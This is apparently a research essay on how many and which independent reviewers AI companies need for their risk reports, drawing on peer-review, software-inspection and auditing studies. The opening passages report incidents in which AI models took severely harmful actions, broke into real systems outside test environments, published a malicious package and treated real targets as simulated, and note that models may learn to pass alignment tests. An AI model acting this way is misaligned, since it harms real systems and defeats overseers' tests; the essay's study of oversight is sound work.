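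In the hacking incidents, the confusion was reversed, and the models treated reality as a test. This makes the follow-up tests hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might stop if the targets were real, or they might convince themselves that real targets were simulated, as Mythos 5 did. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

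A model's stated belief is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. Researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued acting outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without this evidence. When a line of output stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

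Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never run a test with a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the permitted targets.

### Changes after the review

The Nimrod's refuelling equipment was added when the aircraft was already in service, so the checks on the original design could not have covered it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the Review accepted an earlier inquiry's finding on what ignited the fuel, but had new evidence that the fuel came from an overflow. The people who wrote the safety case and their adviser wasted a chance to examine the modified aircraft as a whole.

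AI companies change their products much faster, and METR's May 2026 review was already a model behind when it appeared.

A verdict can also go out of date when new evidence emerges. In March, METR accepted that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. An early version of that model had already broken into real systems, but nobody at Anthropic knew until five months later. The incident might not have changed METR's conclusion, because it involved an unfinished model without its usual safeguards, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the other three. But METR had objected at the time that Anthropic's assessment was failing to catch misbehaviour, and this example was more serious than any METR had cited.

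### Whether companies' claims are ready for review

All this assumes that companies make claims definite enough to check. Cotra doubts that they do so about the risk of losing control of AI. She was writing in September 2026, after the hacking incidents led to proposals that outsiders verify companies' promises to slow down.

Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on such tests. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control. This is the Nimrod's problem on a larger scale, because a reviewer could confirm every claim a company makes and still leave much of the danger unexamined.

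Cotra thinks verification is premature rather than worthless. She first wants new evidence from outside investigators, who would form their own hypotheses about the risk, test them in varied ways, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

Companies may go on making vague claims until somebody tries to check them, and METR's reviews partly support this. In criticizing the staff survey, METR identified what Anthropic would have to ask before it could call a risk "very low". Anthropic would also have found the January break-in later, or perhaps never, if it hadn't been collecting transcripts for METR. But a company can refuse to be specific, as OpenAI did when METR asked it to publish its danger thresholds.

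The reply is most convincing for claims about records and procedures, because a reviewer's questions about them usually have answers. If a company claims that a test environment is offline, a reviewer can check. But if no method exists for establishing what a model would do in a situation nobody can safely create, questioning the company won't produce a precise, well-supported claim about it. For those claims, Cotra seems to be right, and outsiders can help more by doing new research.

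### What a reviewer can do

To find missing hazards, reviewers can write their own list before they read the company's. They can also ask which hazards the company considered and rejected, and why. Greenwell and colleagues recommended asking this about the Swiss waste argument, which used scenarios chosen by an expert panel but didn't list the ones the panel rejected.

Shared assumptions are harder to escape because the reviewer doesn't notice them. Reviewers can guard against this by looking at the evidence before reading the company's interpretation of it. The copies of Mythos 5 did much better when they saw each output without the story around it. That experiment involved an AI model, but people may benefit for the same reason. Reviewers can also ask whether they would accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion.

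When a document describes a safeguard or a test environment, the reviewer can try it out. Trying to open a web page from inside Irregular's tests would probably have exposed the open connection. If the reviewer can't do this, logs and conversations with the people who run the system are better evidence than the written procedure.

Reviewers can guard against false or selected data by asking for the raw records and choosing which ones to inspect. They can also compare the results with a plan written beforehand. Medical researchers register in advance which outcomes a trial will measure, and *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test of whether reviewers notice when the published outcomes differ from the registered ones. An AI company could similarly give reviewers its test plan and danger thresholds before it has any results.

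For behavioural tests, the reviewer should ask whether the model behaves differently when testers make the setting look more or less real. A large change is a warning, but the Mythos 5 replays show that a lack of change isn't always reassuring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so a reviewer needs deliberate tests as well as records from real use.

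Because circumstances can change after a review, its verdict needs an expiry condition. A reviewer can state which model version and evidence the verdict covers, and list the developments that would void it, such as a new model, a removed safeguard or a newly discovered incident.

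## How many independent reviewers are needed

The number of reviewers an AI company needs depends on what it wants from them. Eight may be enough for a stable average score, but twenty may still miss almost a third of the flaws.

For counting purposes, a reviewer is any person or team that reaches a judgement without seeing anyone else's. Five colleagues who discuss a risk report and sign one review count as one reviewer, even if the discussion made their review much better.

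### A steady score

Suppose reviewers mark risk reports out of ten for the quality of their reasoning. Each mark reflects the report's real quality plus the reviewer's error. Averaging several reviewers' marks for the same report partly cancels their errors. If the errors are unrelated, averaging n marks divides the variance of the error by n.

Call one reviewer's reliability r, measured by the intraclass correlation, and set the total variance of a single mark to 1. Quality then contributes r of that variance and error contributes 1 − r. In an average of n marks, error contributes only (1 − r)/n, so the reliability of the average is

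R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. The table applies it to a reliability of 0.34, the average for journal referees, and to 0.2, which is within the range for Norwegian grant reviewers.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average if r = 0.34 | If r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
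| 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Reaching 0.8 therefore takes 8 reviewers in one case and 16 in the other. The first few added reviewers help most. With r at 0.34, going from one reviewer to three adds 0.27, while going from 8 to 16 adds 0.09.

Grant reviewers can be much less reliable than this. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used scores from 412 scientists who had reassessed 48 NIH grant applications, with about 26 people scoring each one. It estimated that the average score from three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. Those figures imply that a single reviewer's reliability is about 0.077 and that reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

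As in the smaller NIH experiment, the agency had eventually funded every application in the study, so the reviewers would probably have looked more reliable if the applications had varied more in quality. Unlike NIH panels, they also didn't discuss their scores with each other.

Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, reached a smaller number by weighing reliability against cost. He repeatedly resampled reviews from a competition for postdoctoral fellowships and concluded that five reviewers per application was a practical optimum. With fewer than five, chance had a large effect, and beyond five, the gains diminished. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* points out that extra reviewers may not help if they are worse than the experts already on the panel.

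Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, asked how precise an average score is. If individual scores have a standard deviation σ, the number of reviewers needed to get within L points of the true average, 95% of the time, is

n = (1.96σ / L)²

If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the NIH's scale of 1 to 5, four reviewers give an average accurate to within 1 point, but it takes 384 to get within 0.1 and about 38,000 to get within 0.01. The NIH was using differences as small as 0.01 to decide which grant applications to fund.

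Kaplan and colleagues had no suitable data on grant reviewers, so they took σ from students rating proposals for short films. Estimating the difference between two applications' scores to the same margin takes about twice as many reviewers per application, because each average has its own error. Nobody can recruit 38,000 reviewers, so it makes sense to stop treating tiny differences in scores as meaningful.

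An AI company with a single risk report has nothing to rank, so precision is the more useful measure. If reviewers' marks out of ten have a standard deviation of 2, four reviewers can estimate the average mark to within 2 points, which would be enough to tell a good report from a terrible one. Estimating it to within 1 point takes 16 reviewers.

### Finding the flaws

A list of flaws improves with extra reviewers in a different way, because one reviewer who spots a flaw is enough to put it on the list. If each reviewer has a probability p of finding a given flaw, each misses it with probability 1 − p. If they work independently, all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the group finds it with probability

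1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the BMJ trial, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or about 28.7%. Seven independent reviewers with that detection rate would together find about 91% of the errors.

That calculation gives every flaw the same chance of discovery. If instead half the flaws are easy to find (p = 0.55) and half are hard (p = 0.024), a single reviewer still finds 28.7% on average, but a group finds far fewer than it would if all flaws were equally easy to find.

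| Reviewers | Share found if all flaws are equally hard | Share found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 49% |
| 5 | 82% | 55% |
| 7 | 91% | 58% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 69% |

Three reviewers find 91% of the easy flaws, so a fourth mostly finds the same ones. Seven reviewers find nearly all the easy flaws but only 16% of the hard ones. Finding 90% of all flaws would take 67 reviewers.

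An average detection rate can't show which column applies. But reviewers in the BMJ trial found biased randomisation far more often than problems with a study's context, so some flaws are harder to find than others. An AI company that hires seven reviewers should expect them to find fewer than 91% of the flaws and to miss mostly the hard ones, such as a danger nobody listed.

A clean set of reviews is less reassuring when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose again that a report has a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. If seven reviewers find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 9% when all flaws are equally hard to find, but only to about 30% when the flaw is equally likely to be an easy or a hard one.

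Two independent reviewers with a given average detection rate miss fewer flaws together when their individual rates differ. If each finds 30% of equally hard flaws, the pair misses 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them. If one finds 50% and the other 10%, the average is still 30%, but the pair misses 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

### Usability tests and software inspections

Software designers have used the same formula since the early 1990s to decide how many people should test a program's interface. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted it to 11 studies in which ordinary users tried an interface or evaluators inspected one. The average p was 0.31, close to the BMJ figure, so five people would find about 84% of the problems. But five is a poor general rule, because p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between studies, and at those extremes five people would find 47%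 or 99% of the problems.

Expertise explained some of this variation. Three groups examined the same telephone banking system. On average, a non-specialist found 22% of the problems, a usability specialist 41%, and someone who also specialised in that kind of interface 60%. By the formula, about four non-specialists would find as many problems as one person with both kinds of expertise.

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others. They argued that a single curve would still work, because adding two independent random processes of the kind they assumed gives another of the same kind. This holds for the total number of reports, including repeats, but not for the number of new problems, because the easy ones run out first.

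Even so, the formula fitted their data very closely. This fit is weaker support than it seems, because they estimated the total number of problems from the same data, and problems that nobody found had little effect on the fit. Their model also tended to underestimate the total slightly.

Experiments with planted faults avoid this difficulty. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, gave nine independent teams a description of a planned software system that contained a known number of faults. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, found that separate teams noticed different faults and so found more together. In one experiment with this method, a single team of three found 35% of the faults and nine teams found up to 78%. If every fault had been equally hard to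 find, the nine teams should have found 98%.

Results from ordinary working conditions are less encouraging. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections of new code at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of experienced developers, and sometimes used two separate teams. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects the inspections found.

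The extra reviewers may still have helped. Nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines, which they admitted was an inaccurate measure. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a controlled experiment by Porter's group in which two inspectors did about as well as four, and better than one. It also cites a literature review that found software inspections catch only 57% of defects on average.

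The best number of reviewers also depends on how much each one costs and how much harm a missed flaw would do. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the benefit per dollar was highest with four evaluations, but that up to 16 were worth paying for. A missed flaw in an AI risk report could do far more harm than a confusing software menu, which would justify adding reviewers if they could find the flaw.

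### Why separate people make the same mistakes

Keeping reviewers apart prevents them from copying each other, but they may still miss the same things. A software experiment published in 1986 measured how much such shared failures matter. At the time, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and running the versions together. If one version failed, the others would outvote it. The plan depended on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

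In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

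Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the program had to tell whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. The students hadn't copied the mistake from classmates, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

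When the researchers asked what had been difficult, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. As with flaws that are easy or hard to find, people who never communicate will still tend to fail in the same places if a few parts of a task are hard for everyone.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. It used 23 models from several developers, each writing in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

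The most common mistake was again geometric. The program had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which is bigger than necessary when the points form a long, thin triangle. The mistake appeared in programs written by different AI models and in different languages, so using several AI models to review a risk report would not guarantee independent reviews.

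Voting still helped, but it removed individual mistakes much better than shared ones. The programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three, deciding by majority, failed on an average of 131. One very bad program, which the others could easily outvote, accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake about circles.

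In each experiment, the programs also shared a specification, the document describing what to build. Knight and Leveson didn't think theirs had caused the shared faults, because an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities, but Ron and colleagues blamed theirs for some of the failures in their experiment. According to Shape of Code, no known published study isolates the effect. The same question arises when every reviewer starts from an AI company's own risk report, since anything misleading in the report may mislead all of them.

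### How many reviewers a group is really worth

For scores, a simple formula shows what correlated errors cost. Let c be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. If each reviewer's error has variance V, the error in the average of n scores has variance

V × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With m fully independent reviewers, the variance would be V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

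m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With a correlation c of 0.3, ten reviewers are equivalent to 10 / 3.7 = 2.7 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number m approaches 1/c, so it stays below about 3.3 however many reviewers are added. Doubling the group from ten to twenty raises m only from 2.7 to 3.0, but keeping ten reviewers and halving the correlation raises it to 4.3. This is a good reason to choose reviewers who differ from each other. Nobody has measured c for AI safety reviewers, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

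In the formula, c is the correlation between reviewers' errors, where an error is the difference between a reviewer's score and the report's true quality. Measured agreement between reviewers is not a substitute for c, because their scores may also correlate when some reports are better than others, and that kind of agreement is desirable. Studies of agreement can't separate these two sources of correlation because they have no measure of true quality.

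For example, suppose that quality contributes a variance of 1 to reviewers' scores. Reviewers also tend to overrate well-written reports, and this shared error contributes 0.6. Errors particular to each reviewer contribute another 1.4. The total error is 2.0, of which 0.6 is shared, so c is 0.3. But the correlation between two reviewers' scores is

(1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.6 + 1.4) ≈ 0.53

The Spearman-Brown formula would then give the average of ten reviewers an impressive reliability of 0.92. Another ten reviewers of the same kind would indeed give very similar averages. But averaging reduces only the individual errors, from 1.4 to 0.14. The share of variation in the average that comes from quality is

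1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.14) ≈ 0.57

Even with unlimited reviewers, it would reach only about 0.63.

The NIH study may contain an example. Reviewers agreed more about the applicant than about most other aspects of an application. Forscher and colleagues suggest this is because past grants and publications are easy to count, and warn that such shortcuts can be reliable without being valid. AI safety reviewers who trust a company with a good reputation could similarly agree with each other and be wrong.

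Measuring shared error requires an answer from somewhere else, such as errors planted in the report or a later event that settles a claim.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Two separate lists of flaws can give a rough idea of how many flaws neither reviewer found. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real flaws and another finds 9, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer found half of all the flaws as well, the 9 must be half of the total, so there are 18:

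total ≈ (12 × 9) / 6 = 18

Together the two reviewers found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different flaws, which leaves about 3 unseen. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in a second catch are marked.

The estimate is too low if reviewers share blind spots. Suppose a report has 100 flaws, half easy to find and half hard, with the same detection rates as before. Two reviewers find about 29 flaws each, with about 15 in common. The formula estimates only 54 flaws in total, because the reviewers rarely find the hard flaws and often find the same easy ones. Nielsen and Landauer's method for two evaluators is equivalent to this one, so it has the same weakness.

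Other problems distort the overlap. If one reviewer has read the other's draft, as METR had read Anthropic's internal review of the pilot report, they will find more of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. If a company gives them different chapters, they will find very few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also tend to inflate the estimate, since two reviewers seldom raise the same one unless they share a misconception. Someone therefore has to check the objections before counting them.

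The method suggests that careful readers missed a good deal in one of the safety arguments that Greenwell and colleagues studied, the case for managing European airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers found 10 and 8 fallacies in it, with 4 in common. This implies about 20 in total, 6 more than the 14 they found between them. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more shared fallacy would lower it to 16, and one fewer would raise it to about 27.

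In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several capture-recapture models on inspections of software requirements with known numbers of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

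A poor estimate can still help someone decide whether to reinspect. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections and found that using an estimate corrected for small samples led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

But the method fails when the lists have nothing in common, because the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues had planned to use it at Lucent but gave up, partly because inspectors often found completely different defects. A company can still infer from two long lists with no overlap that many flaws probably remain, but not how many.

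### When one objection can block a claim

Counting every flaw that any reviewer reports produces the longest list, but the list also includes every reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a company can't rely on a claim if any reviewer objects to it, and each reviewer objects to 5% of sound claims. Seven independent reviewers will all accept a sound claim with probability 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, so the rule blocks about 30% of sound claims.

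A mistaken objection is even more likely when reviewers check a whole argument rather than a single claim. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August report rests on eight numbered claims. If all eight claims in such an argument were sound and seven reviewers checked each one, the chance of at least one mistaken objection would be 94%.

Requiring more objections reduces this problem, but it also lets more unsound claims through. The table shows what seven reviewers would do if each had a 28.7% chance of noticing that a claim was unsound.

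| Objections needed to block a claim | Unsound claims blocked | Sound claims wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 91% | 30% |
| Two | 64% | 4% |
| Four (a majority) | 11% | 0.02% |

A majority vote is a poor way to find flaws because most reviewers miss most of them. Requiring two objections gives some protection against mistaken ones, but it also discards any flaw that only one reviewer has the knowledge to see. The figures also depend on reviewers making errors independently. If a mistaken objection is persuasive enough that several reviewers raise it, requiring two objections will give less protection against it.

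A better procedure is to let any reviewer raise an objection and then have someone check it. A false alarm then takes some of the checker's time, and a correct objection can succeed without a second reviewer's vote. This works only if the checker is competent and has no reason to prefer a particular answer. Some objections will remain in dispute, and someone will have to decide whether to go ahead despite them.

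### Numbers for an AI risk report

For an AI risk report, I would usually prioritize finding flaws, because the company can fix a flaw but can do little with a more precise score. The biggest unknown is how many flaws one expert team finds. If each team had a 60% chance of finding each flaw, as the best-qualified evaluators of the banking system did, three teams working separately would together find 94% of them. But if half the flaws were nearly impossible for any of them to find, a fourth team with the same background would add little.

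| Aim | Assumptions | Reviewers or teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a reliability of 0.8 | Unrelated errors; one reviewer's reliability is 0.34 | 8 |
| The same | One reviewer's reliability is 0.2 | 16 |
| The same | One reviewer's reliability is 0.077, as at the NIH | 48 |
| Average mark out of ten accurate to within 1 point | Unrelated errors; marks have a standard deviation of 2 | 16 |
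| Average as precise as that of 3 independent reviewers | Errors correlate at 0.3 | 21 |
| Average as precise as that of 4 independent reviewers | Errors correlate at 0.3 | No number is enough |
| Find 90% of the flaws | Each reviewer has a 28.7% chance of finding each flaw | 7 |
| The same | The chance is 55% for half the flaws and 2.4% for the rest | 67 |
| The same | Each team has a 60% chance of finding each flaw | 3 |
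| Estimate how many flaws remain | Separate lists of the same material, with false alarms removed | At least 4 |
| Block 64% of unsound claims and only 4% of sound ones | Two objections needed; 28.7% detection and 5% false alarms per reviewer | 7 |

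## How reviewers should be chosen

A fourth team with the same background as the first three may add little, so after the first few teams, who the reviewers are matters more than how many there are. Whoever assembles a panel has to decide which skills it needs and how much its members should disagree. Someone also has to choose who assembles the panel, and in journals that choice affects the verdict more than it affects the quality of the comments.

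### What a specialist adds

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial of specialist reviewers at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* in 2004 and 2005. The researchers randomly divided 129 papers into four groups. Two clinical reviewers read every paper. In two groups, a statistician or other methods expert also reviewed each paper, and in two, the clinical reviewers received a checklist of what a paper should report. Two evaluators who did not know which group a paper was in scored it before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

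Papers reviewed without a methods expert gained about 4.6 points on average, while the two groups with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. The researchers estimated that the expert added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). This is a modest improvement, since the papers' initial scores had a standard deviation of 19. The checklist added 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

The scale measures how fully and clearly a paper describes its research, so the trial doesn't show that methods experts find more errors. Papers with an expert also had three reviewers instead of two, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reviewer. But the largest gains were in areas such as quantitative methods and study design, which suggests the expertise helped.

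The checklist may have failed because reviewers could ignore it, and nobody asked whether they had used it. A checklist seems to work better when completing it is the reviewer's only task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers with an online checking tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process did.

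Credentials are a poor guide to who will review well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded project did not predict better reviews. Working in a university hospital did, but only weakly. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model using all the background information would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

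The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, and editors rated only 7% of these reviews unacceptable, so credentials might predict more in an unscreened group. Still, Callaham and Tercier cite an earlier study at the BMJ in which younger reviewers and those with statistical training wrote better reviews, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

These findings are compatible with the Spanish trial. A panel benefits from a member who covers a subject the others don't, but a more distinguished expert in the same subject may review no better than a less distinguished one. Callaham and Tercier recommend that journals rate every review and choose reviewers by their past ratings. Few AI safety reviewers have much of a record yet, but a company could ask candidates to review an old risk report with planted errors. Choosing well matters more because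 short training courses for reviewers have had only small effects.

METR's May 2026 review shows how specialist knowledge helps a reviewer and how gaps in it limit a review. METR's experience of running trials helped it criticise Anthropic's staff survey. But it lacked expertise in biology and hacking, so it did not look closely at whether AI research would be automated before those fields. It also did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it acknowledged that those sections might show that the risk from automation in those fields was very low.

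Another outside group, MCNAIR, has since examined Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risk from a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1 (MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*). Such reviews help, but dividing the work by subject can leave the links between subjects unexamined. An AI evaluator can't say how hard biology is to automate, and a biologist may not know how close AI research is to automation, so somebody has to ask them both how the two fields compare.

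### Assigned critics and real ones

Expertise is less useful if nobody on the panel wants to find a flaw. The trial at two orthopaedic journals showed that reviewers look harder for errors when they don't like the result.

One remedy is a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against a proposal whatever they privately think. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also defend an alternative. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise earlier research as showing that groups perform better with either technique than when they rely on experts without built-in conflict. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is sceptical of such role-playing and argues in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that the best decisions need authentic disagreement.

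Both may be right, because the research compares assigned critics with no critics, while Nemeth compares them with critics who believe their own objections. A company should prefer a qualified reviewer who really thinks its conclusion is wrong. If it can't find one, it can at least assign someone to argue against the conclusion and treat the assignment seriously. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, describes an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing the case against buying it and then defend that case under questioning.

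Real opponents can also work together in an adversarial collaboration, where they design a test and agree beforehand which results would count against each of them. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this with a neutral team, using brain recordings from 256 people. One theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and the other predicted sustained synchronisation towards the back. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), neither central prediction was fully confirmed. The neutral team declined to name a winner, and in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, each side gave its own interpretation of the results. The collaboration didn't end the dispute, but it made both sides commit to predictions that the data could contradict.

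### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The eleven concerned participants were specialists, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

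They barely converged. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives these median estimates:

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

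Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond human ability in every field. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

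The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A top crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

A larger tournament run by the institute in 2022 had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion changed neither specialists' nor superforecasters' views much, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers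 by mid-2025, so their accuracy hasn't settled the matter either. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. That is a reason not to fill a panel with generalists, though someone can misjudge the pace of progress and still be right about the danger.

A panel whose members have real disagreements about AI risk will probably still have them after two months, and a company that insists on a consensus may just get vague wording. Adversarial collaboration looks more promising for narrow claims. For example, before Anthropic surveyed its staff, it could have agreed with a critic on the questions, the possible answers and the result that would count as a warning. They would have had much less to argue about afterwards.

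### Fresh eyes and familiarity

Reviewers who return to the same company know where to look, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer. But they may stop questioning assumptions they have already accepted. Homewood and colleagues add that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make their reviews too favourable.

Financial regulators have tried different compromises. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must step down after five years, but the firm can stay. European Union rules generally require listed companies to change firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions.

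Research on American companies gives little support to replacing auditors more often. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and found no evidence that they became more likely after many years. New auditors may look worse than they are, because companies in trouble may change auditors more often. But new auditors also have to learn how a client works, and so would a new reviewer at an AI company.

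The five-year limit would be too long for AI, since one reviewer could cover 10 to 20 of Anthropic's risk reports in that time. Replacing one or two panel members each year would add new perspectives while keeping some members who remember last year's answers.

### Who picks the reviewers

Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, and researchers have compared these reviewers with the ones editors choose. In *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006) studied 100 papers that each had one reviewer of each kind. They scored the reviews without knowing who had suggested the reviewer. Reviewers suggested by authors wrote reviews nearly as good as those by editors' choices, scoring 2.24 out of 5 against 2.34, but they were kinder. The article also cites a similar study by Schroter and colleagues of 329 papers at ten journals.

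The largest study, *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022), covers 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*.

| | Suggested by authors | Chosen by editors |
|---|---|---|
| Wager and colleagues: reviewers recommending acceptance at first | 47% | 35% |
| Wager and colleagues: reviewers recommending rejection at first | 10% | 23% |
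| Schroter and colleagues: reviewers recommending acceptance | 57% | 46% |
| Schroter and colleagues: reviewers recommending rejection | 13% | 24% |
| Acuna and colleagues: papers accepted when all reviewers were of this kind | 89% | 67% |

The 22-point *PLOS ONE* gap may exaggerate the effect, because papers with only author-suggested reviewers may have been better to begin with. But when a paper had both kinds of reviewer, the ones its author had suggested still rated it higher. In the study by Wager and colleagues, the two kinds of reviewer made similar recommendations once authors had responded to the criticism, so the bias may matter most in reviewers' initial recommendations.

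Authors also seem to know who will be harsh. *PLOS ONE* let them name people they did not want as reviewers. Editors occasionally chose these people anyway, and these reviewers gave lower marks than the editors' other choices, though there were only 72 such reviews. Some may have been rivals with a grudge, but an AI company's list of unwanted reviewers would still be a good place to look for a committed critic.

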